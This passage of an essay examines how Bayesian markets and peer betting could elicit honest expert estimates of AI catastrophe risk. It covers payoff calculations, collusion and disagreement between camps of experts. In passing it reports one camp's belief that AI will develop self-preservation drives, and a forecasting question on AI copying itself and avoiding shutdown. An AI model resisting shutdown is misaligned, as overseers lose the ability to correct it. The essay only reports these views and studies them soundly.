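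This result depends on the majority condition. Suppose the organiser traded with anyone who was willing. An expert who believed the answer was yes could say so and buy at any price below $36.36, for an expected gain of $6.61. If she said no instead, she could sell at any price above $36.36, for an expected gain of $20.25. She would do better to lie, because a random price is more likely to be above her estimate than below it. Baillon says the organiser could instead require one-third of each side to be willing, or all of them, but he prefers a majority because a few mistakes are then less likely to stop the trading.

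Experts might be reluctant to trade, because a buyer should wonder what a well-informed and eager seller knows. According to economists' no-trade theorem, rational people with a common prior won't bet against each other merely because they have different information. To avoid this problem, the market maker tells a buyer only that there are willing sellers, not how many. The buyer already knew that some experts disagreed with her, so she has no reason to change her estimate. The market also runs only once, because if the organiser published the number of buyers and sellers during trading, everyone would know the endorsement rate and have nothing left to bet on.

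The proof also assumes that experts care only about their expected earnings and have already formed their opinions, so it doesn't show that 41 cents would persuade anyone to spend hours studying the question.

### Making the reward larger

A more valuable asset would strengthen the incentive. With a $10,000 asset, each expert would expect to earn $41. A cheaper option is to draw the price from a narrower range. Baillon's proof works for any distribution in which every price is possible, and Tereick points out that an organiser who knows roughly what to expect can make trade more likely by concentrating the draw on the relevant prices. In the running example, drawing only from $20 to $45 raises the chance of a trade from 9% to 36% and the expected payoff from 41 cents to $1.65.

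Lehmann describes a Bayesian market in which the organiser chooses the price, and suggests that the organiser may be able to guess a sensible one. In the running example, $35 would work. A poor guess such as $40 would remove the incentive, because everyone would want to sell and nobody would trade.

A Bayesian market's reward doesn't shrink when the catastrophe is very unlikely, the way it does under the Brier score. A market with a threshold of 0.1% pays as much as one with a threshold of 5%, provided the experts are equally uncertain about how their colleagues will answer.

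That uncertainty may be hard to preserve when surveys of AI researchers' opinions are already public. Suppose the experts in the example had first seen the answers of 90 similar colleagues, of whom 27 said yes. Their prior would become Beta(30,70), still with a mean of 30%, but the gap between w1 and w0 would shrink from 1/11 to 1/101, and the expected payoff would fall from 41 cents to half a cent. Baillon says the best questions are ones people have never asked themselves or anyone close to them. Most AI researchers have probably already thought about or discussed p(doom), though they may know less about how their colleagues would answer at a particular threshold.

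### Agreeing on the same answer

Unlike the two bridge engineers, experts in a Bayesian market can't profit by agreeing to give the same answer. If they all say yes, there are no sellers, so the organiser doesn't trade and everyone earns zero. The same happens if they all say no. Baillon assumes that people take part only if they expect a positive payoff, so there is no equilibrium in which they take part and all give the same answer.

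Real panels usually pay experts a fee for taking part, which weakens this argument. Experts might then join even if they expected no trades, and someone who was alone in answering differently would gain nothing by it. But the experts would still expect to earn more if they all told the truth than if they colluded to give the same answer.

But the market has another equilibrium, in which every expert says the opposite of what she believes. If 30 of 100 experts believe yes, 70 say yes. An expert who believes yes now expects fewer yes answers than experts who believe no expect, so she says no and sells. Her expected payoff is the same 41 cents. Baillon observes in his working paper that the answers would still separate the two types of expert. But an organiser who didn't know the answers were reversed would report an endorsement rate of 70% instead of 30%.

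Baillon considers the mirror equilibrium unlikely because it pays only if everybody switches together. Respondents think of the true answer first, and they know that the others do too. He also suggests telling them that lying alone would lower their expected payoff. This seems convincing for a panel of experts who answer separately, since they would have to organise a reversal that earned them no extra money.

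A more likely problem is that some people misunderstand the rules or answer carelessly. The working paper addresses this problem for an earlier version of the market, in which respondents named the prices at which they would trade instead of accepting or refusing a random price. In that version, telling the truth is still the best choice as long as people who believe the answer is yes are more likely to say yes than people who believe it is no.

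The organiser can even add mistakes on purpose to protect anonymity. In Baillon's example, each answer has a 50% chance of being replaced by a random one. Nobody could then tell whether a recorded yes was genuine, which might matter to an employee of an AI company whose managers would dislike her answer. But the noise halves the difference between the asset values that the two types expect. The payoff depends on the square of that difference, so the payoff would fall to a quarter or less, at most 10 cents in the running example.

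### Panels as small as four

Baillon's main proof assumes infinitely many respondents, so no single answer can change the asset's value. With 100 experts, a single yes raises the value of a $100 asset by $1, which is more than the 41 cents an expert expects to earn by answering truthfully. Tereick's variant removes this influence by leaving each expert's own answer out of the asset she trades. In the running example, each expert's asset would depend on the other 99 answers, and the expected rates of 4/11 and 3/11 would stay the same.

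Baillon proposes a version that needs only four people. Each respondent trades an asset whose value is the share of yes answers among three others, chosen at random. If the three all agree, the organiser cancels the trade, so the asset in any completed trade is worth one-third or two-thirds of its maximum. Baillon gives its expected value as (1 + w1)/3 to someone who believes yes and (1 + w0)/3 to someone who believes no. In the running example, these are $45.45 and $42.42 for an asset with a maximum value of $100.

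His formula is slightly off because it treats the expected endorsement rate as if it were known. A completed trade is evidence about the rate, since three people are more likely to disagree when opinion is evenly divided. Allowing for this gives expected values of $46.15 and $43.59. The expert who believes yes still expects the higher value, so answering truthfully is still profitable, but after allowing for cancelled trades, each expert expects to earn only about two cents. To match the incentive in the panel of 100, the organiser would need an asset worth about $2,000.

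### What the organiser pays

Every expert expects to make a profit, so somebody has to expect a loss. That is the organiser. When the experts trade, a panel of n costs her

n(2w − 1)(w − p)

times the maximum value of the asset. This is what she pays the winning side minus what she collects from the losing side. At a price of $32, for example, with 25 experts saying yes, she pays 75 sellers $7 each and collects $7 from each of the 25 buyers. Her net cost is $350. If 45 say yes, she pays 45 buyers $13 each but collects as much from each of 55 sellers, so she makes $130.

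If she shares the experts' prior, her expected cost for the whole panel is $41, since each of the 100 experts expects to gain 41 cents. Her actual result can be far from this average, but Baillon shows that it must lie between a profit of n/8 (here $1,250) and a loss of n (here $10,000). The experts in this example trade only within a narrow range of prices, so the worst possible loss is about $7,300, which would require almost everyone to say yes. Baillon warns that the maximum cost could become a problem for very large samples.

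The experts also bear risk. A seller at $32 loses $13 if the endorsement rate turns out to be 45%. When an expert trades, her expected gain averages $4.55, but the standard deviation of the result is roughly $14. To avoid billing experts for their losses, an organiser could pay them a fee in advance and deduct any losses from it.

### Events nobody will live to see

Baillon proposed using Bayesian markets for events that cannot be verified in a forecaster's lifetime. His examples are whether anyone will discover extraterrestrial life before 2200 and whether climate change will become a serious problem for future generations. An AI catastrophe before 2100 also fits this description. The experts' pay doesn't depend on the outcome, so the chance that they won't survive to collect gives them no reason to report a lower risk.

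He also suggests asking what would have happened if someone had acted differently. An organiser could then pay for estimates of the risk "if regulators do nothing" even if the regulators act, which isn't possible with a proper scoring rule.

The drawback of this freedom is that the market never tests whether the experts are right. If 36 of the 100 experts say yes and everyone has told the truth, the organiser knows that 36 experts put the probability of catastrophe at 5% or more, but not whether they have good reasons. If a flawed study had misled all 36, their answers and their pay would be the same. The 36% endorsement rate is also not a probability of catastrophe. It would be the same whether those 36 experts put the probability at 6% or at 60%.

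The majority can be a poor guide even on a plain statement of fact. Suppose, as in the slides *Follow the money* (Baillon, Tereick and Wang), that 20% of experts would endorse a statement if it were true and 10% if it were false. Most experts reject the statement either way, so an organiser who always sides with the majority will reject it even when it is true. *Follow the money, not the majority* (Baillon, Tereick and Wang, 2025) proposes using the profits of buyers and sellers to decide whose answer to trust. Those profits may be a better guide, but they still depend entirely on what other experts said.

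## Peer betting: a fixed price and a reward for effort

The theory of the Bayesian market assumes that experts have already formed their opinions. *Peer betting to elicit unverifiable information* (Baillon, Peker and van der Zee, 2025) accounts for the effort of forming them and reduces the trade to a single yes-or-no answer. In peer betting, answering yes is a bet that the endorsement rate will be above an announced price, and answering no is a bet that it will be below.

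The organiser first announces the price m, the endorsement rate that she and the experts expect before anyone has studied the question. The experts then answer without seeing one another's answers. If a share w of them say yes, the payments are

(w − m) × stake for each yes, and

(m − w) × stake for each no.

A negative amount is a loss. If all the experts give the same answer, the organiser cancels the bets.

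In the running example, the price is 30%, the mean of the experts' common prior. With a stake of $100 and 36 yes answers out of 100, each yes earns $6 and each no loses $6. An expert doesn't know the final count when she answers, so she has to estimate it. If her research leads her to yes, she expects 36.4% of the answers to be yes, so she expects to gain $6.36 by saying yes and lose the same amount by saying no. If it leads her to no, she expects 27.3% to be yes, so she expects to gain $2.73 by saying no. As long as the others answer truthfully, she maximizes her expected payoff by answering truthfully too.

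A Bayesian market takes two steps, and most draws of its random price lead to no trade. In peer betting, an expert's answer is itself the trade, so she always has money at stake unless the panel is unanimous. She expects to earn $3.82 on average on a $100 stake, compared with 41 cents from a $100 asset in the Bayesian market. However, the organiser has to know what the experts expect in order to set the price, and may set it wrongly, which can't happen when the price is random.

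Peer betting also differs from paying experts to agree with one another. Lehmann gives the example of two players who earn a reward if they label a picture identically. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx should just write "lynx", because her partner probably won't know the species. Similarly, an expert who believes yes in the running example expects 64% of her colleagues to say no, so she would say no if the organiser paid for matching answers. Under peer betting she says yes, because she expects more yes answers than the price implies.

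### The stake that pays for an afternoon's work

Suppose the research costs an expert c, counting the value of her time. If everyone else does the research and answers truthfully, she gains by doing it too when

c / stake < m(w1 − m) + (1 − m)(m − w0).

The right side is what she expects to win per dollar of stake. With probability m she concludes yes and expects to win w1 − m, and with probability 1 − m she concludes no and expects to win m − w0. If she guesses instead, she expects the endorsement rate to equal the price, so neither answer earns her anything on average.

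With m = 0.3, w1 = 4/11 and w0 = 3/11, the right side is about 0.038. Work that costs an expert $200 therefore needs a stake of about $5,240. A Bayesian market with prices drawn from the whole range would need an asset worth $48,400 to give her an expected $200.

The two products in the condition are always equal, because each is the variance of the experts' beliefs about the endorsement rate. For the first product, m(w1 − m) = E(w²) − m² = Var(w). The stake therefore has to exceed c divided by twice that variance, so experts who know little about their colleagues' views need the smallest stake.

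The required stake is larger when some experts guess. Baillon and colleagues show that if a share T of the panel does no research and says yes at random with probability m, the endorsement rate moves less and the right side is multiplied by 1 − T. If half the panel guesses, the other half need a stake of about $10,480. Whatever the stake, there is also an equilibrium in which nobody works. It pays zero, less than the experts would earn if they all worked, so they have no reason to prefer it unless they dislike risk.

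A bigger difficulty for AI catastrophe is that the model assumes experts have no opinion until they do the research, whereas most AI researchers already have one. Suppose a researcher puts the risk at 20%, so she would answer yes to a question with a 5% threshold, and another afternoon's reading has a 10% chance of changing her answer to no. The reading then adds only about $0.0055 to her expected winnings per dollar staked, and the stake needed to make $200 of work worthwhile rises to about $36,700. Peer betting therefore gives the strongest incentive to do research to experts who are undecided about the particular threshold.

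### Who bears the losses

With a stake of $5,240, each of 100 experts expects to earn $200, so the organiser expects to pay $20,000, which just covers the cost of the research. The actual amount depends on how many experts say yes, and could be very different. If 36 say yes, they win $314 each, the other 64 lose $314 each, and the organiser makes about $8,800. If only 15 say yes, she pays out about $55,000.

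An expert who has done the work and answered honestly still loses money more than a third of the time, and the standard deviation of her result is about $700. Baillon and colleagues think that loss aversion is unlikely to matter much for the small sums used in surveys, especially if respondents start with some credit, but that reasoning doesn't extend to stakes of thousands of dollars. They also warn that very risk-averse respondents might prefer an equilibrium in which everyone gives the same answer without working, since the organiser would then cancel the bets.

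An expert could lose at most about $3,600, by saying no when everybody else says yes, so paying each expert a fee in advance to cover that loss would cost $360,000 for the panel. Forgiving losses, so that a wrong bet earns nothing, would be cheaper. Honest answers would still earn more on average than dishonest ones, but guessers would earn money too. The extra reward for research would also be half as large, so the stake would have to double. In the running example, the panel would then cost about $79,000, four times as much as when experts bear their losses.

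Risk-averse experts might also accept a lottery. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) starts from any truthful mechanism whose payments have a fixed minimum and maximum. It rescales each payment to between 0 and 1 and uses the result as the respondent's chance of winning a fixed prize. Since she can only win or lose, she wants the highest possible chance of winning, however much she dislikes risk.

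The drawback is that effort makes less difference to the result. In the running example, an expert who guesses has a 50% chance of winning the prize, while one who works has a 52.7% chance. For that difference to be worth $200, the prize has to be about $7,300, and since roughly half the panel wins, the lottery would cost about $387,000. Zhang and colleagues restore part of the effect of effort by dividing a set of questions into groups and holding a separate lottery for each group. Their method requires many similar but independent questions. A series of probability thresholds for the same catastrophe wouldn't qualify, because an expert who says yes at 10% must also say yes at 5%.

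Organisers should also avoid a bonus for the highest earner. At a price of 30%, an expert who answers no can earn at most 30% of the stake, while one who answers yes can earn almost 70%, so an expert who only wants to come first should say yes whatever she believes.

### Where the price would come from

The theory holds only if all experts expect the same endorsement rate before doing the research. They may differ in how sure they are of that rate, so this assumption is weaker than a full common prior, though Lehmann calls it "barely weaker". Baillon and colleagues themselves call the assumption strong, and describe three situations in which it is plausible. The question may be so new that nobody has reason to expect more of one answer than the other, so the price is 50%. Another group's answers may already be public. Or the respondents may have no idea what to expect and accept the organiser's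 figure.

AI researchers have some idea what to expect, so the organiser can't simply choose a figure for them. If she announces a price other than the 30% they expect, the incentive weakens quickly.

| Announced price | Stake needed for $200 of work | What a guesser would earn at that stake |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | none is enough: everyone says yes | – |
| 28% | $19,600 | $390 |
| 30% | $5,240 | $0 |
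| 33% | $9,900 | $300 |
| 35% | $24,400 | $1,220 |
| 40% or 50% | none is enough: everyone says no | – |

At a price of 33%, an expert who does no research can answer no and expect to win three cents per dollar staked. The organiser has to pay that to everyone before she pays for any effort. At prices above 36.4%, even experts who believe the answer is yes expect to win by answering no.

The organiser might take the price from an earlier survey, but would have to repeat one of that survey's questions word for word, with a similar group of researchers. In the survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, the share who gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction varied by 13 percentage points with the wording, and in the running example only prices within a nine-point range work.

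She could instead ask a pilot group the question and publish the result. In a health survey, Baillon and colleagues used the previous week's answers as the price, starting from a pilot of 50 people. Publishing the result gives everyone the same expectation but, as in a Bayesian market, it also reduces the uncertainty that the reward depends on. If the experts in the running example treat the pilot group as similar to themselves, and 30% of the group says yes, each published answer adds about $476 to the stake needed to make $200 of work worthwhile. The stake is $10,000 after a pilot of ten people and about $29,000 after a pilot of 50.

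For this reason, an old survey may be more useful than a recent one. Experts who have seen AI change a lot since 2023 can't be sure that the old endorsement rate still holds. But they may all expect it to have moved in the same direction, and then the old rate is the wrong price.

If the price is wrong, the organiser can tell from the answers which way to move it. If she announces 50% and everyone says no, she knows it was too high. *Peer Truth Serum* (Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic, 2017) uses a similar correction in a related mechanism, where the organiser publishes the distribution of all past answers and updates it after every round. In early rounds the published figures may be far from what respondents believe, so the theory assumes that when respondents disagree with a figure, their beliefs are at least on the same side of it as the truth. But each respondent takes part only once, which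 suits a website with thousands of reviewers better than a field in which the organiser may have trouble recruiting a hundred experts.

### Experts close to the threshold

So far we have assumed that everyone who believes yes has the same expectation about her colleagues. In reality, an expert who puts the risk at 4.9% and one who puts it at 5.1% expect almost the same endorsement rate, so they will want to make the same bet, even though they should answer a 5% threshold question differently.

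Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025), in *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*, study this problem for several mechanisms. Dasgupta and Ghosh's mechanism, one of these, pays a respondent for matching a peer, minus the probability of matching by chance. The average payment is the same as in peer betting with a correct price. In the paper's main example, each respondent's signal is the sum of a shared part and a personal part, both following the same bell curve. Honest answers are then an equilibrium only when the threshold is at the median, so that half the respondents should say yes.

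Suppose instead that the threshold is higher and 30% of experts should say yes, so the organiser announces a price of 30%. In their example, an expert exactly at the threshold expects 38% of her colleagues to say yes. If she is just below it and honestly answers no, she loses about $420 on average at a stake of $5,240. If everyone else answers truthfully, the most pessimistic 44% of experts do best by saying yes, rather than only the 30% who should.

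With a fixed price, this could grow over repeated rounds, because each additional yes makes saying yes more profitable. Resetting the price to the latest endorsement rate would limit the growth, but answers would then tend to drift towards an even split between yes and no, whatever threshold the organiser had announced. Reluctance to lie would hold some experts back, but a stake large enough to pay for research also makes honesty expensive for anyone near the threshold.

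The safest question is therefore one that should split the panel in half, such as whether the risk is above the median from an earlier survey. This would also justify a price near 50%. The wording still matters, because experts favour round numbers. If the earlier median was 5% and many people gave exactly that figure, well over half may say "at least 5%" and well under half "more than 5%". Such a question also wouldn't help a government that wants to know how many experts put the risk above 20%.

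### Betting on AI against other hazards

Organisers can avoid setting a price by having experts bet on one hazard against another. Baillon and Xu (2021), in *Simple bets to elicit private signals*, propose two ways to do this and illustrate them with films. A person who has just seen a film bets that its rating will be higher ("top") or lower ("flop") than that of another film drawn at random from a known collection. She wins a fixed prize if she is right, and should bet top if she liked the film.

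The ratings can come from box-office figures or from the bets themselves, in which case a film's rating is the number of other viewers who bet top on it. Using the bets requires at least two viewers per film. Suppose two experts study AI and two study engineered pandemics. The first AI expert wins a top bet if the other AI expert bets top and a chosen pandemic expert bets flop. She wins a flop bet if they do the reverse. If everyone makes the same bet, nobody wins.

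In threshold betting, the respondent instead chooses which of two films, the one she saw or the random one, will be rated above a stated level. The threshold applies to the rating, whereas in a threshold question it applies to the respondent's own probability.

Both bets tolerate risk aversion because the prize is fixed. Respondents may disagree about how likely people are to enjoy a film, but each must expect the same of all the films before seeing one, and she must learn more from her own reaction about the film she saw than about the others. Top-flop betting also requires the ratings to be independent. Baillon and Xu say that elections are unsuitable because people don't expect the same of every candidate.

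The same problem arises with hazards. Suppose everyone expects 30% of AI experts, but only 2% of asteroid experts, to put the chance of a catastrophe from their hazard at 5% or more. An AI expert who puts it below 5% still expects about 27% of her colleagues to put it at 5% or more, so she bets top. An asteroid expert bets flop whatever she has found. Their bets would therefore reflect only what everyone already knew about the two hazards.

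Giving each hazard its own threshold could help. The organiser might ask whether the risk is above the median from an earlier survey on that hazard, so that experts expect roughly half of each group to say yes. Threshold betting would suit this better than top-flop betting, which requires independence, because AI and pandemics are hardly independent when AI might help someone design a virus. But with threshold betting, everybody can win if everybody backs their own hazard. The organiser can withhold the prize when both hazards get the highest possible rating, but this again requires the ratings to be independent.

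Baillon and Xu also give a test for whether a collection is suitable. Before learning anything new, a respondent should be indifferent between betting on her own item and betting on a random one. An organiser could offer AI experts this choice before they start their research. If most of them already preferred to bet on AI, the collection would be unsuitable.

Individual AI systems would make a better collection. Each expert could receive the safety evidence for one anonymous system, assigned at random, and bet on whether it will be judged dangerous by more reviewers than another system will. Before reading the evidence, she would have no reason to expect this of one system more than another. The bets would reward careful reading and show which systems worry experts, but they would not reveal the probability of a catastrophe.

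Rankings have the same limitation. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (2026) proposes paying each respondent for a full ranking of items, based on how many pairs she orders the same way as her peers. In simulations with 25 respondents and 30 items, truthful rankings earned more than random ones. The simulations didn't include a respondent who copies the conventional order, which is the obvious shortcut for an expert ranking hazards with well-known reputations. A panel could also rank AI first whether it thought the risk was 1% or 30%.

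## When experts belong to camps or have a stake in the answer

In the running example, all 100 experts start with the same expectations about one another, learn something about the group from their own conclusions, care only about their pay and answer independently. Few AI experts meet all four of these conditions.

Suppose an expert concludes that the risk is above the 5% threshold, but nobody else in her department worries about it. She expects only 10% of the panel to say yes. In peer betting at a price of 30%, she expects to lose 20% of her stake by telling the truth and to gain 20% by saying no. At the $5,240 stake that pays for an afternoon's research, she expects to make about $2,100 more by lying. In her case the bet is worse than a flat fee, which would give her no reason to lie.

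The Bayesian market also gives her a reason to lie. Trades happen at prices between $27.27 and $36.36, all of which she thinks are too high. If she says yes, she will refuse to buy and earn nothing, but if she says no, she can sell at any of those prices. Averaged over the prices the organiser might draw, she expects to make $1.98 on a $100 asset, nearly five times what an expert with ordinary expectations earns by answering honestly.

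### How much difference the mechanisms tolerate

Baillon proves that his market still rewards honesty when experts' priors differ, provided each expert's expectation is closer to the average expectation of those who share her answer than to the average of those who don't. Suppose an expert believes the answer is yes and expects an endorsement rate of e, which lies between w0, the average expectation of those who answer no, and w1, the average of those who answer yes. As a buyer, she trades at prices from w0 up to e and expects to gain (e − w0)²/2. As a seller, she trades at prices from e up to w1 and expects to gain (w1 − e)²/2. She therefore expects to gain more by answering honestly when e is above the midpoint of w0 and w1.

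In the running example the midpoint is 31.8%, so an expert who believes yes should say yes if she expects 33% but no if she expects 31%. The expert who expects 10% is 17 points from the average of those she disagrees with and 26 points from the average of those she agrees with, so the theorem doesn't cover her. Baillon recognises this kind of case, saying that the market's assumptions fail for people who see themselves as fundamentally different from the rest, for example because of their political views, and therefore expect others to disagree with them.

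The test for peer betting is simpler, since the expert's expectation only has to be on the right side of the price after her research. Suppose half the panel belongs to a concerned camp, whose members reason as if they had seen five yes answers and five no answers. The other half belongs to a sceptical camp, whose members reason as if they had seen one yes and nine no.

| Camp | Expected endorsement rate if she concludes yes | If she concludes no | Better bet at a price of 30% |
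|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 54.5% | 45.5% | yes, whatever she concludes |
| Sceptical | 18.2% | 9.1% | no, whatever she concludes |

The organiser would learn which camp each expert belongs to but nothing about her conclusion. Nobody would have a reason to do research, since it couldn't change anyone's bet.

Baillon mentions a similar difficulty with panels that mix experts and laypeople. A yes-or-no question then has four types of respondent instead of two, because an expert who says yes and a layperson who says yes expect different answers from the group. Baillon and colleagues needed a homogeneous group to avoid this problem, so they restricted their health survey to students.

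### Whether AI experts form camps

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, two-thirds of them academics, and found two clusters of belief. People in one cluster see AI as a controllable tool, and tend to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that we can always switch off an AI that behaves badly. People in the other see future AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop drives towards self-preservation and control. Respondents rated the statement that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57.

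The clusters are looser than these averages suggest. Field draws a link between two beliefs if their correlation is at least 0.25, and at that level one belief accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. Only about ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship, and about 90% of the people Field invited didn't reply. The groups did mostly agree that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, a view held by 77% of the sample.

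Field's results give some support to the idea that the camps differ only in what they have read, in which case an organiser could bring them together by sharing the reading. About 63% of respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. It is the theory that AI systems with very different goals would pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. The least concerned respondents knew least about such concepts, but people who find a theory implausible also have less reason to study it.

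The same question had already come up in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where four months of argument and prizes for persuasion moved neither side. In *The Extinction Tournament*, Scott Alexander (2023) suggested that many participants hadn't really encountered the arguments about extinction before, and that a couple of months, shared with a dozen other topics, was too little time to absorb them.

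*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports a test of this explanation from April and May 2023. Eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, spent eight weeks in discussion with eleven people concerned about AI. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group and had to summarise that person's views. Both groups learned to state the other's arguments well, but the sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 only rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because of how governments and the public were responding to AI, which was unrelated to the debate.

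At the end, the highest estimate among the sceptics was 2% and the lowest in the concerned group was 2.4%. Ignorance of the other side's case is therefore unlikely to explain why these people disagreed. The gap doesn't show that the whole field splits in two, because the organisers had picked people who disagreed.

New evidence may not bring the sceptics and the concerned group together soon. The participants looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and would narrow the gap between them. One of the best was whether an evaluator such as METR would find that AI systems can copy themselves and avoid being shut down, but learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap on average. Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the rest to differences in general outlook. The sceptics reasoned from how slowly the world usually changes, and doubted long chains of theoretical argument.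 The concerned group started from the fact that many species died out after a more intelligent one arrived.

The tournament's results fit this explanation. The Forecasting Research Institute found that participants who gave higher estimates of AI risk also tended to give higher estimates of nuclear and biological risks, which special knowledge of AI wouldn't explain. Neither side has a clearly better record to which the other could defer. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and domain experts performed about equally well on those questions.

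### Disagreeing about AI and disagreeing about colleagues

The Overcoming Bias blog post *Rationality Requires Common Priors* argues that lasting disagreement is easy to explain if people have different priors and hard to justify if they share one. By that reasoning, the two camps probably have different priors about AI. The Bayesian market and peer betting, however, require a common prior about how the panel will answer. Two experts who never agree about AI can still both expect 30% of their colleagues to say yes.

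There is less evidence about what experts expect of each other. Karger and colleagues report that the tournament's strongest proponents of AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of it. This is partly good news for the mechanisms, because it suggests that people who would answer yes do tend to expect more agreement. Overestimation alone also doesn't show that priors differ. In the running example, experts who believe yes are reasoning correctly when they expect an endorsement rate of 36.4%, even though the average across all possible panels is 30%.

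Worryingly, a whole camp may share the overestimate, whatever answers its members give. A concerned expert who answers no to a particular threshold question might then expect more yes answers than a sceptic who answers yes, as in the table of the two camps. To find out, an organiser would have to compare the predictions of people in the same camp who give different answers.

The participants who best predicted other people's views gave lower estimates of every risk. They may have been better judges, but if most participants gave low estimates, anyone who gave a low estimate and assumed that others agreed would also have predicted well. A mechanism that pays people for predicting the panel's answers may therefore reward members of the larger camp merely for being in it.

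### Why publishing earlier answers doesn't unite the camps

An organiser could try to give everyone the same expectations by publishing the results of an earlier survey, but each expert could then infer little about her colleagues from her own conclusion. Once the experts in the running example have seen 90 earlier answers, 27 of them yes, the gap between w1 and w0 is only 1/101, and peer betting needs a stake of about $48,000 to pay for $200 of research.

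The smaller gap also makes the Bayesian market more fragile. Before publication, lying became profitable for an expert who believes yes only if they expected over 4.5 points less than others who believe yes. After publication, a difference of half a point is enough.

Publishing survey answers brings the camps' expectations closer together, but not by enough to ensure that experts bet in line with their own conclusions. Suppose the organiser publishes 27 yes answers and 63 no answers. A member of the concerned camp, who started with five imaginary yes answers and five no answers, now counts 32 and 68. A sceptic, who started with one and nine, counts 28 and 72. If the concerned expert concludes no, she still expects 31.7% of the panel to say yes, so at a price of 30% she bets yes. If the sceptic concludes yes, she expects 28.7% and bets no. However many real answers the organiser adds, the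 camps still differ by four imaginary yes answers, while an expert's own conclusion counts as only one. Even this partial convergence assumes that both camps trust the survey equally.

Publication reduces the temptation to lie. A sceptic who concludes that the answer is yes expects to lose 1.3% of her stake by saying so, down from 11.8% before publication.

### Experts who care about the decision

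The mechanisms assume that an expert doesn't care what the organiser does with her answer. But an AI researcher may want her answer to encourage regulation, bring more money to safety research or reassure her employer's investors. Lehmann points out that when advisers have political views of their own, they behave very differently and organisers need other mechanisms.

At a stake of $5,240, an expert who believes the answer is no expects to make about $286 more by saying no than by saying yes. But a high endorsement rate might lead a government to fund a research programme. If that programme is worth $1 million to her, she would expect to do better by saying yes as long as she thinks her answer raises the chance of funding by more than about three in ten thousand.

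Outside interests cause trouble even when the organiser can eventually check the outcome. Wüthrich, York and Parkes, in *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, imagine a city that asks experts for the probability of an extreme storm within five years and then decides how much to spend on flood barriers. Some of the experts have ties to construction companies, and others own property that the barriers would make less valuable. Unless the decision ignores the experts altogether, no payment scheme with a finite budget can guarantee the spending that their true beliefs would justify. If the city spends ℓ times the experts' average probability, the error in the worst case is at least about

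(γ/β) × ℓ²/n,

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. Here γ is the total size of the experts' outside interests, β is the budget for paying them and n is the number of experts.

A larger budget therefore helps, but a larger panel helps only if the newcomers have less at stake than the existing members. If everyone has the same outside interest, γ grows as fast as n and the error stays the same. Bribes are easier to prevent because a large enough budget makes it unprofitable for an outsider to outbid the organiser. But all these results depend on paying experts according to whether the storm comes. Wüthrich and colleagues know of no model that deals with outside interests when the organiser can only compare answers with one another.

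Baillon and colleagues do cover a milder problem, in which one answer is slightly embarrassing. Let a be what it costs an expert to say yes, and d what it costs her to lie. She reports a yes honestly if

a < d + 2(w1 − m) × stake.

In the running example, the last term is about $667. An employee of an AI company who would pay $300 to avoid saying yes should therefore still say yes if that is her conclusion, even if she doesn't mind lying. Research also becomes less attractive to her, because it may lead her to the embarrassing answer, so the stake has to rise from $5,240 to about $7,600. If she would pay much more than $300 to avoid saying yes, the model predicts that she will skip the research and say no.

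The model assumes that everyone finds the same answer embarrassing. But an employee of a company that builds AI may suffer for saying yes, while an employee of a charity that warns about AI may suffer for saying no. These pressures would cancel out in the endorsement rate only by luck.

Anonymity protects experts from their employers, and randomly replacing some of the answers protects them even if the records leak. Neither measure helps with an expert who wants to influence policy, because her aim is to shift the group's combined estimate. Anonymity may make her more willing to give an answer she doesn't believe, since nobody can confront her with it later.

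Baillon warns that his market works less well if honest respondents expect others to answer strategically. Suppose everyone expects a tenth of the experts who believe no to say yes in the hope of bringing about regulation. Honest experts who believe yes then expect 42.7% of experts to say yes, and those who believe no expect 34.5%. In peer betting at a price of 30%, yes is therefore the better bet for every honest expert, whatever they believe.

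The Bayesian market is less affected because its price is random. Trades shift to prices between $34.50 and $42.70, and an honest expert's expected gain falls only from 41 cents to 33 cents. The organiser would still report, on average, that 37% of experts believe yes, when the true share is 30%.

### Coordination in a small field

Neither mechanism pays anything if the whole panel gives the same answer, but part of a panel can profit by agreeing on an answer. Suppose 30 of the 100 experts agree to say yes without doing research, and the other 70 answer honestly. On average, 51 experts say yes. In peer betting at a price of 30% and a stake of $5,240, each of the 30 earns about $1,100, compared with $200 for honest work. Nearly all of this money comes from the 49 honest experts who say no. Even in a group of ten, each member would earn about $370. In a Bayesian market, each of the 30 would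 expect to earn at least $1.70 on a $100 asset, about four times the reward for honesty.

Researchers in a small field have many chances to make such agreements, and money needn't be the motive. If a campaign urged its supporters on the panel to say yes, they would also earn money by doing so. Recruitment can add to the risk. Rosenberg and colleagues found their concerned participants partly through recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and from the wider effective altruism community. That is a sensible way to find people who can explain a position, but a paid panel recruited this way would include many people who know one another.

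Experts can also influence each other without colluding. For both groups in that project, one of the most informative questions about the future was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is most likely because participants would take such a change as a sign of surprising new evidence. Experts who defer to their peers in this way are being honest, but twenty such answers contain less evidence than twenty reached independently.

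One defence against collusion is to base each expert's pay on the answers of people she is unlikely to know. For this reason, the picture-labelling game that Lehmann describes matched its players at random for every picture. An organiser could let a researcher in California bet only on the answers of researchers in Europe and Asia. A group of friends would then have to recruit people abroad to raise their pay.

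### Asking within camps, and other replies

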